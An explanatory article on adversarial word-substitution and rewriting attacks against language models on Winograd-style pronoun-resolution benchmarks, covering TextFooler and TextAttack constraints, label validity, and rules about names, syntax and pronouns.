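# Meaning-preserving constraints for adversarial text: names, syntax and pronouns in Winograd-style tasks

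## Winograd schemas, adversarial edits and valid labels

An adversarial edit is a small change to a text that makes a language model answer wrongly. Researchers use such edits to look for faults in models. If a model answers correctly, then fails once somebody swaps a name or reorders a clause, it was presumably relying on something other than the sentence's meaning. This inference assumes that the edit doesn't change the right answer. The assumption is fairly safe for film reviews, since a favourable review stays favourable when "film" becomes "movie". It is much less safe for a Winograd schema, a pair of sentences in which changing a single word reverses the answer.

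### Winograd schemas

The classic pair of sentences comes from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," most people read "they" as the councilmen. When "feared" is changed to "advocated", they read it as the demonstrators. Grammar permits either reading in both sentences, so readers rely on knowing that a council might refuse a permit because it fears violence or because the applicants advocate it.

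The councilmen and the demonstrators are the two *candidates*, the people or things that the pronoun might refer to. "Feared" and "advocated" are the *special words*, and each sentence is the other's *twin*. (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2023), in *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality*, call only one word of the pair special and the other "alternate".)

Linguists describe the task with two overlapping terms, *coreference* and *anaphora*. Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing, as the name and the pronoun do in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school", an example from Porada (2025), *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*. Anaphora is reference back to something already mentioned, and the expression a pronoun refers back to is its *antecedent*. Coreference and anaphora usually occur together, though "Paris"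 and "the French capital" can corefer without either one depending on the other. Winograd schemas use only the simple case, in which both possible antecedents are noun phrases in the text.

Some candidates are *named entities*, meaning proper names of people, places, organisations or products. This affects which edits preserve meaning. Replacing "Ann" with "Claire" throughout a sentence doesn't change the facts it describes, but replacing "trophy" with "coin" changes what will fit in a suitcase.

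### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test built from such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, as an alternative to the Turing test. The test takes one sentence from each pair at random and asks which candidate the pronoun refers to. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history whose authors include two of the people who built the test, list six requirements for a valid schema:

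- The two sentences are identical except for a word or two.
- Each contains two noun phrases and a pronoun.
- The natural readings pick different candidates.
- The candidates' basic properties do not settle the matter. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic" fails, since pills cannot be pregnant.
- Word association does not settle it either. A racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast fails, because "racecar" and "fast" so often appear together.
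- Both sentences sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader never notices the ambiguity.

Pairing protects against shortcuts that use only the text the twins share. A program that always picks the nearer candidate, or the first one mentioned, gives the same answer to both twins and is right on exactly one, so it scores 50% over a random draw of twins. A shortcut that uses the special word itself can still succeed, which is why the ban on word association has to be a separate requirement.

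That requirement is also hard to enforce, because whether words "often appear together" depends on which texts one counts. Kocijan and colleagues report a later finding that 37 of 273 items break it. In one, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and the owner must get "it" repaired. This item breaks the requirement because people repair roofs far more often than trees.

The collection is small, and most researchers use either 285 sentences or the first 273 of them. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, produced about three schemas an hour. Writing them was difficult mostly because English restricts what a pronoun can naturally refer to, in ways that linguists have not fully worked out. If an expert works this slowly, there is little reason to expect an automatic edit to produce, by chance, a pair that reads well.

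For several years machines did badly. At the only competition, in 2016, the best entry got 58% on a set of 60 related pronoun problems. Scores rose with language models trained on very large amounts of text. One 2018 system replaced the pronoun with each candidate, chose the version its language model gave the higher probability, and scored 63.7%. In late 2019 RoBERTa reached 90.1% after further training on thousands of similar problems, and in 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no such training. People score between about 92% and 96% in most studies.

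More recent models make few errors on the set. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 200 of the items to several models, inspected by hand every item that at least one model got wrong, and removed five as badly written. This method would miss a bad item if every model matched its recorded answer. Among the models of January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the other 195 items, with three errors. Most of the models failed an item in which someone without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, a bad idea "because it got full of ink", where "it" refers to the coffee. Removing the five bad items lowered the average error count only from 16.6 to 15.0, so most of the errors were real and the recorded answers in this set are mostly sound.

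A high score on the unedited sentences is still weak evidence of understanding. The items have been on the web for more than a decade, and Kocijan and colleagues report an argument by Yanai Elazar and others that the apparent progress came partly from lax scoring, leftover cues in the items, and knowledge leaked through the training text. Porada finds that language models that do well on standard coreference tests often fail in ways one would not expect of a person when the context changes slightly. Both points are reasons to test models on edited versions of the sentences.

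### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (*WINOGRANDE*, 2019) built WinoGrande, the larger test in this family, with paid online workers. Its items have a blank where the original test has a pronoun. In a typical item, a door opens louder than a window "because the _ had less grease on its hinges", and the model must choose the door or the window. A rule that forbids changes to the ambiguous pronoun therefore has no effect on a WinoGrande item unless the attacker extends it to cover the blank.

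The workers wrote about 77,000 questions in pairs, and the two questions in each pair shared at least 70% of their words. Three other workers then checked each question, and about 53,000 passed. A question passed if a majority chose the intended answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words right around the blank did not reveal the answer.

Sakaguchi and colleagues then applied an automatic filter named AfLite. They tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 questions, discarded those, and used the tuned model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers. They then trained 64 very simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists. If at least 75% of the classifiers tested on a question answered it correctly, the question probably contained a statistical giveaway and became eligible for removal. Each round removed up to 500 questions. This left 12,282 questions,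 of which 1,767 form the test set. The full release has 43,972 because it keeps filtered-out questions for training. People scored 94.0% and RoBERTa 79.1%.

The filter evaluated questions one at a time, so it often removed a sentence and kept its twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the remaining questions had no twin; Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. By either count, a large part of WinoGrande has no guarantee that shared cues cancel out. Kocijan and colleagues also found plainly defective items, including one where a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths and the question is which of the two were square.

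The 2019 scores are out of date. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) tested models on the original English test set as well as their translation. On the English set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.6% and GPT-5 83.5%. Claude ran in its default thinking mode, Gemini with a minimal allowance for reasoning and GPT-5 with none, so the ranking may reflect the settings as much as the models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 81.5% for its largest model and 79.5% for a smaller one. Both are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, and both were tested without worked examples.

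Claude's figure leaves little room for improvement. While translating WinoGrande, Ojastu and colleagues found that 89 of the 1,767 unedited test items, or 5%, were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. A flawless reader who matched the recorded answer on half of these would score about 97.5%. Four open-weight models averaged 56.5% on the flawed items, close to chance, against 81.3% on the ordinary ones.

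### What counts as an adversarial example

Vendrow and colleagues informally describe adversarial examples as inputs with small, sometimes imperceptible changes that can drastically alter what a model does. This description is nearly enough to define them for images, because a pixel can change too slightly for people to see. A changed word is always visible, so researchers working with text have to specify which changes are allowed.

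The usual way is to state two conditions. Let F be the model, x the original text and x_adv the edited text. Then x_adv is an adversarial example for F if

- G(F, x_adv) is true, and
- C_i(x, x_adv) is true for every constraint i = 1, …, n.

G is the *goal function*, which tests whether the model answered wrongly. For an item with recorded answer y, it is true when F(x_adv) ≠ y. With only two candidates, this means the model picked the other one. Each C_i is a *constraint*, a yes-or-no test that compares the edited text with the original, such as "no proper name has changed" or "at most two words differ". An attack also needs a search procedure, which proposes edits until one satisfies the goal function and every constraint, or until the search is exhausted. The *attack success rate* is the share of correctly answered items for which the attack finds such an edit.

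In this definition, y is the correct answer for x. The attack reuses y as the answer for x_adv, but neither condition requires it to still be correct. An edited item has *label validity* if the recorded answer is still correct and a reader can still work it out. If the constraints allow an item to be changed into its own twin, which has the other answer, a model that understands both sentences perfectly is counted as failing.

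Vendrow and colleagues object instead that adversarial examples generally do not resemble the awkward cases that arise in real use. That seems right for strange, computer-optimised strings of text. It is less convincing for a sentence in which Ann has become Claire, since models are given new names all the time.

### Same meaning, same answer, natural wording

Calling an edit "meaning-preserving" can conflate three properties: the edited text describes the same situation as before, it has the same correct answer, and it is worded as a fluent speaker would word it. An edit can have any of these without the others.

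Putting the first half of the councilmen sentence into the passive can invalidate its recorded answer. Kocijan and colleagues give a version from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence." The council still denies the permit and the English is still natural, but readers now generally take "they" to be the demonstrators. The meaning of the whole sentence has changed, but only because the pronoun now refers to someone else, so comparing who did what in the first half would not reveal the change.

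Reordering can cause the same problem. Suppose a text says "Ann has no children, but Barbara has two sons, Carl and David," and the next sentence says that "her" children are in elementary school. The children are Barbara's. If the clause about Barbara comes first and the one about Ann second, readers try to interpret "her" as Ann, notice the contradiction, and can't tell whose children are meant.

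The correct answer can also stay the same when the meaning changes. If someone renames Ann consistently, in the sentence and in the answer options, the text is strictly speaking about a different woman, but the answer carries over with the new name. An attack on a Winograd item must preserve the correct answer. The other two properties matter mainly as evidence that it has done so, and because we learn little about how a model handles English from its errors on garbled English.

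People sometimes disagree about whether an answer is still determinable. Two of the Estonian study's authors independently labelled the whole translated test set and could mark items as undecidable. They matched the intended answers on 95% and 92% of items, about normal for people on this test. But one marked 22 items undecidable and the other 106, with only eight in common. One person's judgment that an edited item is still clear is therefore useful but noisy evidence.

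### The trade-off

Let A(x) be the set of all edits of x that pass every constraint. Dropping a constraint can add edits to A(x) but never remove them, so an attack that tries every edit in A(x) will succeed at least as often as before. The added edits are exactly those that only the dropped constraint blocked. If that constraint was useful, some of them change the correct answer or make it unclear.

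In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 items correctly before they are edited. Under strict constraints, an attack succeeds on 20 items, 18 of which still have valid labels. Under loose constraints, it succeeds on 60, of which 30 have valid labels. The looser attack finds more real faults, but its 60% success rate is double the rate at which the model is demonstrably wrong, and identifying the valid items requires a separate check.

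Machine translation gives a rough idea of this problem in real data, although it is not adversarial. A qualified translator working with Ojastu and colleagues compared 1,617 WinoGrande items with machine translations made from a simple prompt, and found that 246 of the translations (15.2%) had lost or altered the original meaning. Four open-weight models averaged 66.1% on those translations, against 77.9% on human translations of the same items. Where the machine translation had kept the meaning, the gap was much smaller (70.8% against 74.1%). Some of the altered items may well have kept their answer, so the larger gap is probably not all label error. Still, anyone who saw only the scores would have attributed the whole drop to the models.

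An attack should do worse than a translator in this respect, because it keeps only the edits that change the model's choice. When a model is accurate, the edits most likely to change its choice are those that change the correct answer. Attacks on better models should therefore have a larger share of false alarms among their successes, unless the constraints exclude those edits.

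## How an attack enforces its constraints

An attack program can enforce a constraint before an edit, by excluding certain words from editing, or after it, by discarding the result if it fails a test. Most attacks do both. Excluding words matters more on Winograd sentences, because the usual tests on edited text often can't distinguish a sentence from its twin.

### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) introduced TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until a model changes its answer. It was aimed at film reviews, news articles and similar texts, and at models such as BERT that are now old, but its parts are still a good guide to how word-substitution attacks work. The program needs only the probability the model gives each possible answer, with no access to the model's internals.

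The Winograd collection includes the sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," in which "he" refers to Sid. Replacing "convince" with "understand" gives the sentence's twin, in which "he" refers to Mark.

1. The program deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's answer depends on it. It ranks the words by this score.
2. It crosses off the *stopwords*, very common words such as "the" and "when".
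3. It takes the top remaining word and looks up substitutes. Each word in its vocabulary has a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that synonyms point in similar directions. The program takes the 50 nearest words whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.
4. It drops substitutes with a different part of speech, then drops those that change the sentence too much. To judge the second point, it uses a separate model that turns whole sentences into vectors.
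5. It queries the target model with every version that remains. If any of them changes the answer, it returns the one most similar to the original and stops.
6. If none does, it keeps the substitute that most lowers the probability of the correct answer, provided that one lowers it at all, and moves on to the next word. The attack fails when the words run out.

The score in step 1 has a simple formula. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer Y for text X, and let X∖w be the text without word w. The importance of w is

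I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w),

as long as the model still answers Y without w. If the deletion makes the model switch to another answer, the program adds the rise in that answer's probability. With only two candidates, the probabilities sum to 1, so the rise equals the fall and the score doubles.

Suppose the model gives Sid a probability of 0.90. Without "theory" this falls to 0.88, so "theory" scores 0.02. Without "convince" it falls to 0.45 and the model's answer changes to Mark, so "convince" scores 2 × 0.45 = 0.90. These numbers are invented, but a model that understands the sentence should show this pattern. The ranking therefore tends to put the special word first, so the attack starts with the word it most needs to leave alone.

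The attack is much weaker without the ranking. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was still 68.3%, compared to 11.5% with the ranking.

Only the stopword rule applies before the program proposes substitutes. The word-vector cut-off, the part-of-speech filter and the sentence comparison then screen the proposed substitutes. No step tests whether the label is still valid. Jin and colleagues require that people's judgments stay the same, but they checked this afterwards, using human judges and samples of 100 texts.

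### Rules that freeze words

TextAttack is an open-source library that rebuilds published attacks from interchangeable parts. Its documentation lists rules such as the stopword rule under "pre-transformation constraints". These use only the input and a word's position, and return the positions the attack may edit. The library applies them before the ranking, so the attack makes no queries on frozen words.

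With TextFooler's list, the stopword rule prevents the attack from changing six of the eleven words in the Sid sentence: "his", "to", "but", "couldn't", "him" and the pronoun to be resolved, "he". The attack may still edit both candidates ("Sid" and "Mark"), the special word ("convince"), "explained" and "theory".

TextAttack has several other rules of this type:

| Rule | What it freezes | Effect on a Winograd item |
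|---|---|---|
| Stopwords | Every word on a list | Usually protects the pronoun, rarely the special word |
| Indices | Chosen word positions | Can protect anything, but each item needs its own list |
| Phrases | Chosen words or phrases | Should protect names, but misses capitalised ones |
| Input field | A whole part of the input, such as the answer options | Keeps the options fixed, so a name changed in the sentence no longer matches them |
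| Repeat edits | Any word that the attack has already changed | Stops a word from drifting through several substitutes |
| Cap on changed words | Everything else, once the attack reaches the cap | Gives little protection, since twins may differ by one word |

A cap on the share of words an attack may change is a natural safeguard for long texts. A 10% cap allows two changes in a text of 20 words. Two changes will seldom turn a good review into a bad one, but a single change can turn a Winograd sentence into its twin, which has a different answer.

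The phrase rule is weak because of a bug in TextAttack's published code. The rule converts the protected phrase to lower case but not the text it searches. To freeze "Sid", it searches for "sid", finds nothing, and leaves the name open to editing. Freezing the name by position avoids the problem.

### What a stopword list protects by accident

Jin and colleagues left stopwords unchanged to avoid breaking the grammar, so any protection for pronouns is a side effect, though a fairly dependable one. TextFooler's stopword list includes "he", "she", "it", "they" and their other forms. If the user supplies no list, TextAttack uses the one from NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. That list also includes the pronouns, as the tutorial *Stop words with NLTK* shows.

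Connectives are less safe. TextFooler's list, as TextAttack reproduces it, includes "although", "but", "unless" and "while". It lacks "because", "though" and "since". The lists from NLTK and from Snowball, a project for reducing words to their stems, include "because" but omit "although".

Replacing one conjunction can change an item's correct label. In the WinoGrande item about the door that opened louder than the window "because the _ had less grease on its hinges", the answer is the door. If "because" becomes "although", the answer is the window. TextFooler's list of words it won't replace doesn't include "because", and the two words have the same part of speech, so only the similarity tests could block the swap.

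The attack cannot edit the blank in that item, for an unrelated reason. TextAttack's word splitter strips leading underscores, so a bare blank becomes an empty string and is never added to the list of words the attack may edit.

No standard stop word list exists that would fix the gaps. In *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018) compared 52 English lists containing 2,066 different words. Only 64 of the words (3.1%) appeared on more than 80% of the lists. Some lists included "has" and "have" but not "had", and Nothman and colleagues judged such omissions arbitrary.

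The stopword rule also misses capitalized stopwords because it is case-sensitive. It freezes "he" but not "He" at the start of a sentence. Anyone attacking Winograd items would do better to freeze the pronoun and the connective by position than to rely on a list compiled for another purpose.

### Tests on the edited text

TextAttack's part-of-speech filter tags the old word and its substitute in the same context, up to four words before and three after, and compares the tags. It can't block a swap between "convince" and "understand", or between "feared" and "advocated" in the councilmen sentence, because all four words are verbs.

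Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler keeps only substitutes with the same part of speech as the original word, but their released code lets nouns and verbs replace each other. When a user asked about this on GitHub, TextFooler's author confirmed that it was deliberate.

The tags also don't distinguish singular from plural. An attack could therefore replace "councilmen" with "councilman", and "they" would then fit the demonstrators better than the intended answer. TextFooler makes this kind of change in one of the outputs that Jin and colleagues print, where "faces" becomes "face" and the result reads "their computer animated face are very affective".

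A grammar checker should catch "face are". TextAttack offers a constraint that uses the checker LanguageTool and, by default, rejects edited text with more errors than the original. But it should still allow the sentence about the councilman, which is good English.

The sentence comparison catches a different sort of mistake, the nonsensical substitution. In the phrase "like a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the comparison and with "mise" when it did not. The comparison removes some of these substitutions, but slightly fewer attacks succeed.

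However, short sentences pass the sentence similarity test automatically. Jin and colleagues found the similarity score more stable for texts longer than 10 words. The rebuilt TextFooler compares stretches of 15 words around the change, and its settings make TextAttack's sentence test give any shorter text a perfect score. The Sid sentence has 11 words and the councilmen sentence has 12, so neither is checked unless the input also includes the question and answer options and reaches at least 15 words.

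That leaves the word-vector cut-off as the only constraint that can prevent a swap between "convince" and "understand". The developers of TextAttack found that TextFooler's released code uses a cut-off of 0.5, which is weaker than the paper's 0.7. Experimenters who report using TextFooler therefore need to state the version and settings. Published attacks set their thresholds so differently that TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing their success rates directly.

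### Comparing with the original or with the previous step

In TextAttack, each constraint has a setting that determines whether an edited text is compared with the original or with the version just before the latest edit. These two are the same for the first edit but can differ greatly after several.

The TextFooler paper is inconsistent about which text each new version is compared with. Its prose describes a comparison with the source text, but its pseudocode uses the current, partly edited text. TextAttack's reimplementation uses the text from the previous step.

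The attack's similarity threshold allows an angle of at most 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) between the two sentence vectors, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.88. If the attack compares every edited text with the original, the final text stays within 0.5 radians of the original. If it compares each text with the previous step, the limit after k edits is 0.5k radians. Three edits could then turn the vector by 1.5 radians (86 degrees) and reduce the similarity between the first and last texts to 0.07, even though every step met the threshold.

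The constraint as stated allows this worst case, though real edits seldom all push in the same direction, and the 15-word stretch shifts with the edited word.

The rule against editing the same word twice prevents a similar drift in single words. Without it, an attack that compared each step only with the previous one might move from "convince" to "understand" through a chain of substitutes, each close to the last.

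Comparing with the original text is better for Winograd items than comparing with the previous step, but it doesn't solve their main problem. The ranking makes it likely that the attack edits the special word first, and at that point the previous step is the original text, so the two comparisons are the same.

### Freezing names and replacing them

Nothing in TextFooler protects names. A rule that freezes them needs a named-entity tagger, a program that labels the names in a text, and a few lines of logic:

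```
before the attack:
    frozen = empty set
    for each position i in the original text:
        if the tagger labels word i as part of a name:
            add i to frozen

before each substitution:
    allow an edit at position i only if i is not in frozen
```

The rule tags the original text once, rather than retagging each new version, because an edit elsewhere in the sentence could change how the tagger labels a name and leave that name unprotected halfway through the attack. When an attack also inserts or deletes words, the positions of the tagged words shift, so the program has to convert old positions to new ones. TextAttack keeps a map for this.

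TextAttack's own tutorial, *The importance of constraints*, builds the opposite rule, which lets the attack change a word only if the tagger labels both the old word and the new one as names. The developers present this as an exercise "for fun" and try it on news articles. In the first successful attack, "Turner Newall" became "Knapp Newall", "Federal Mogul" became "Federal Titan", and the model's classification of the article changed from business to science and technology.

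Both changes alter company names. The attack left the first company's initials, "T N", unchanged elsewhere in the article, so they no longer match its name. "Titan" was presumably substituted because it is a near-synonym of the ordinary noun "mogul", which has nothing to do with the company. The article is still about business after both changes, but in a Winograd sentence, renaming a candidate in only some places could leave the reader unsure how many people there are.

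*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that replaces names in a more controlled way. The attack ranks words by combining the model's reliance on each word with the effect of that word's best substitute. It replaces ordinary words with dictionary synonyms, and names with other names of the same type, such as one place for another. Among names of the same type, it picks the one that occurs most often in texts with a different label.

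Freezing names keeps the candidates fixed, but then the attack can't show whether the model's answer depends on the names. Ren and colleagues' policy can, because it replaces names with others associated with the wrong answer. Choosing names this way makes sense when the labels are news topics, but little sense when they are "first candidate" and "second candidate", because no name is associated with either label.

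Besides matching the old name's type, a new name in a Winograd item must be used consistently, differ from the other candidate's name and suit the pronoun. TextAttack's component for replacing people's names draws new names at random without checking gender, and its option for consistent renaming is off by default. If "Sid" became "Emma", most readers would take "he" to be Mark, and the recorded answer would be wrong even if the renaming were consistent.

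### When the tagger misses a name

A rule that relies on a tagger to find names can't protect the names the tagger misses. Suppose a sentence has two names and the tagger finds each with probability 0.9, independently. It finds both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so in 19% of such sentences at least one name is unprotected. Without independence, the figure could range from 10%, if the tagger always misses both names together, to 20%, if it never misses both.

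Small error rates also add up in the part-of-speech filter. According to *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011), good taggers of the time labelled about 97% of words correctly but got every word right in only 55–57% of sentences.

An attack keeps only the edits that make the model err. If changing a name is an effective way to do that, sentences with a missed name will make up more than 19% of the attack's successes.

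Taggers also mislabel ordinary words as names. TextAttack's developers noticed that their tagger often did this with the first word of a sentence, probably because of the capital letter. Under a freezing rule, this error only prevents the attack from editing that word, but the tutorial's rule lets the attack change it as if it were a name. A freezing rule should therefore treat doubtful words as names, while a replacement rule should act only when the tagger's confidence is high. TextAttack's name-replacing component requires a confidence of at least 0.7.

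Winograd items give the candidates as answer options, so a program can search the sentence for those names, such as "Sid" and "Mark", and freeze every match. It needs a tagger only for names that aren't candidates.

### Rules written into prompts

Newer attacks often have a language model rewrite the whole text. Word positions in the original and the rewrite then no longer reliably match, so rules based on position stop working. TextAttack applies its stopword rule only to word swaps, on the assumption that paraphrasing a phrase containing stopwords is acceptable. That assumption may not hold if the phrase contains the ambiguous pronoun.

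Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, built an attack of this type and tested it on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political claims. One model explains why the target gave its answer, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth model scores how similar the rewrite is to the original. If the rewrite fails to fool the target or scores too low, the process repeats with feedback, for up to eight rounds. In a simpler version, the rewriting model also does the first two steps.

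The attack instructs the rewriting model to preserve meaning, and a judge model scores the result. Only the score is a constraint, because the rewriting model might not follow the instruction. Sultana and colleagues required a score of at least 6 when Llama-3-70B was the judge and at least 7 when it was GPT-4o. Llama rated every pair either 1–2 or at least 6, so its score was in effect a yes-or-no verdict.

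Llama's similarity scores were not always reliable. When Sultana and colleagues read the successful rewrites from the simpler version, they found that Llama had scored many as highly similar to the original even though they were much shorter and kept only fragments of it. They recommend using GPT-4o as the judge instead, which may well help detect missing content but not distinguish a Winograd sentence from its twin.

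An attacker can prompt the rewriting model to keep both names and the pronoun, then use a short program to check that each still appears as often as before. This check catches dropped or altered names and takes almost no compute. It doesn't catch the passive version of the councilmen sentence, which keeps both candidates and "they" but changes who feared violence.

Another option is to have a second model resolve the pronoun in the rewritten text, and to discard the rewrite if the answer differs from the recorded one. This tests label validity directly, but the second model may share the target's weaknesses. If both give the same wrong answer to a valid rewrite, the check discards evidence of a real fault in the target. The check also keeps a rewrite with a wrong label if the correct answer has changed but both models still give the recorded one.

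## What rules on names, syntax and pronouns can guarantee

A second model's verdict on an edited sentence is only as reliable as that model. Rules about the form of a text avoid this weakness, because a short program can check whether two names match. What these rules guarantee about the correct answer follows from the definitions and can be worked out almost entirely from one example: "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." The sentence's twin replaces "convince" with "understand".

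The sentence has two ambiguous pronouns, "he" and "him", so its author called it a Winograd schema only "in the broad sense", as Lo and colleagues note. The second pronoun adds no difficulty, because it would be "himself" if both referred to the same man. "He" is Sid in the original and Mark in the twin, and "him" is the other man in each case.

### Sufficient and necessary rules

Let c(x) be the correct answer for text x. A set of rules is *sufficient* if every edited text x′ that passes them has c(x′) = c(x), with any new names carried over into the answer, so no text that passes is given a wrong label. It is *necessary* if every edit that keeps the answer passes, so no valid test is discarded. One counterexample is enough to show that a set of rules is not sufficient, or that it is not necessary.

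An edit can also leave the question without a clear answer. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern started from "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner," where the winner is Bill, and looked for a replacement for "jealous" that would make the winner Frank. "Pleased" doesn't work, because Frank might be pleased about either man's win. Rules sufficient to preserve meaning must exclude this kind of edit too.

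Theorists who study attacks on classifiers in general have met the same problem. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two definitions of a successful attack. Let h be the model and z any input the attack may turn x into. The attack succeeds

- under the *constant-in-the-ball* definition, if h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z;
- under the *exact-in-the-ball* definition, if h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z.

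The "ball" is the set of inputs within a given distance of x. Text attacks use the first definition, since their goal function compares the model's new answer with the old label for x. The attacker already has that label, so no new ones are needed. The second definition requires the true answer at every point in the ball, as *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) also explains, and for Winograd sentences this means asking people.

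The definitions agree if no allowed edit changes the correct answer. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) calls such edits "label preserving" and notes that researchers usually assume this without saying so. When edits can change the correct answer, the first definition gives absurd results. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of a parity function, which computes whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any bit in the set changes the correct answer, so even the true function counts as failing on every input.

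Changing the special word in a Winograd sentence changes the correct answer. Suppose an attack can turn each sentence about Sid and Mark into its twin and has no other useful edit. A model that understands both sentences answers Sid to one and Mark to the other, and the attack succeeds on both. A model that always answers Sid gets only the first sentence right, and the attack on it fails because the model still answers Sid when it reads the twin. The attack success rate is 100% for the model that understands and 0% for the one that ignores the special word, so invalid edits can hide real faults as well as produce false ones.

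### Names

The simplest rule forbids changing either name. This keeps the answer options matched to the text, but it doesn't prevent an edit from turning the text into its twin, which has the same names.

Consistent renaming is looser. Let r map old names to new ones, such as Sid → Paul and Mark → George. The program applies r to the sentence and the answer options, so the correct answer changes from c(x), here Sid, to r(c(x)), here Paul. This works if r never gives two people the same name, the new names suit the pronouns, and readers know nothing about the names that bears on the question.

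Consistent renaming can change the answer when the names carry information about the people. One item in the Winograd collection reads "This book introduced Shakespeare to Ovid; it was a major influence on his writing." Here "his" refers to Shakespeare, since Ovid had been dead for more than fifteen centuries. Replacing Ovid with Goethe, who was born long after Shakespeare died, makes "his" refer to Goethe. The names are the special words in this item, so renaming reverses the answer. In another item, Kirilov cedes the presidency to Shatov because he is more popular, or less popular in the alternate version. An earlier version named Medvedev and Putin, but Davis changed the names because anyone could look up which of them was more popular. Ordinary first names, chosen at random, avoid the problem.

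Swapping the two candidates gives "Mark explained his theory to Sid but he couldn't convince him." The correct answer changes from Sid to Mark, but it is still the man who did the explaining. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) used this swap to test models in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*. A model that relies on the names gives the same name after the swap, when it should give the other one. They swapped candidates only if the sentence stayed clear and the reason for the answer still applied, which was true of 131 of the 273 items.

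A swap renames Sid to Mark and Mark to Sid at the same time. A program that swaps the names in the sentence but not in the recorded answer mislabels every item it edits.

A recorded answer can pick out a candidate by name, by position or by role. Levesque and colleagues use position, and their Answer 0 is always the party that the sentence mentions first. The three labels come apart under different edits:

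| Edited sentence | Correct name | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him (unedited) | Sid | First | Explainer |
| Paul explained his theory to George but he couldn't convince him | Paul | First | Explainer |
| Mark explained his theory to Sid but he couldn't convince him | Mark | First | Explainer |
| The theory was explained to Mark by Sid but he couldn't convince him | Sid | Second | Explainer |
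| Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't understand him (twin) | Mark | Second | Listener |

Only the twin changes the role, so an attack program should store the role and derive the name from it. This is easy when the program made the edit itself, but harder when a language model has rewritten the whole sentence, because the program must then identify who did the explaining.

Changing one candidate's name is safe under the same conditions as changing both, provided every mention of it changes. In another item, Adam "can't leave work here until Bob arrives to replace him", and the next sentence is about what would have happened if Bob had left home on time. If only the second "Bob" becomes "Carl", the reader has to guess how Carl is connected to Adam.

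### Candidates without names

Many candidate answers in Winograd tasks are common nouns. A named-entity tagger finds no names in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," so a rule that freezes names still allows edits to both candidates, "trophy" and "suitcase."

Replacing common nouns consistently is not safe either, because a common noun describes the thing it refers to. In "I put the heavy book on the table and it broke," "it" refers to the table. Replacing "heavy book" with "butterfly wing" in both the sentence and the options changes the referent to the wing.

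Some replacements keep the answer but spoil the item. In the published version of the item about vehicles, a delivery truck zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast. An attack could replace the truck with a racecar without changing the answer, but the item would then break the rule that word association must not give the answer away.

Swapping common nouns often produces nonsense. Trichelair and colleagues give the example of Sam, who has broken both his ankles and is walking with crutches. After the swap he has broken both his crutches and is walking with ankles.

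Freezing the words of the answer options works for "the trophy" and "the suitcase" as well as for names. It fails on an item in which John hears "a man humming and whistling", because the answer option calls this man "the hummer". The original collection has fewer than 300 items, so someone could mark such exceptions by hand.

### Syntax

The weakest rule on syntax, matching parts of speech, lets the twin through. A stricter rule compares parse trees, which show how words group into phrases. Both Sid sentences have the same tree, with V standing for either verb:

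[Sid [explained [his theory] [to Mark]]] but [he [couldn't [V him]]]

According to Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, the twins were meant to prevent programs from inferring the answer from sentence structure. If structure doesn't determine the answer, an edit that preserves structure can still change the answer.

A grammar checker doesn't help much. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took 1,039 news samples in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sample into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per sample. Even a perfect checker would pass the twin sentence, because it is grammatical.

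Preserving who did what to whom seems more promising. Programs can represent this as a meaning graph, in which points stand for people, things and events, and labelled links show their roles. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs to change meanings on purpose, for example by making a snake the victim of a tiger's bite instead of the biter. A constraint could instead reject any edit that changes the graph.

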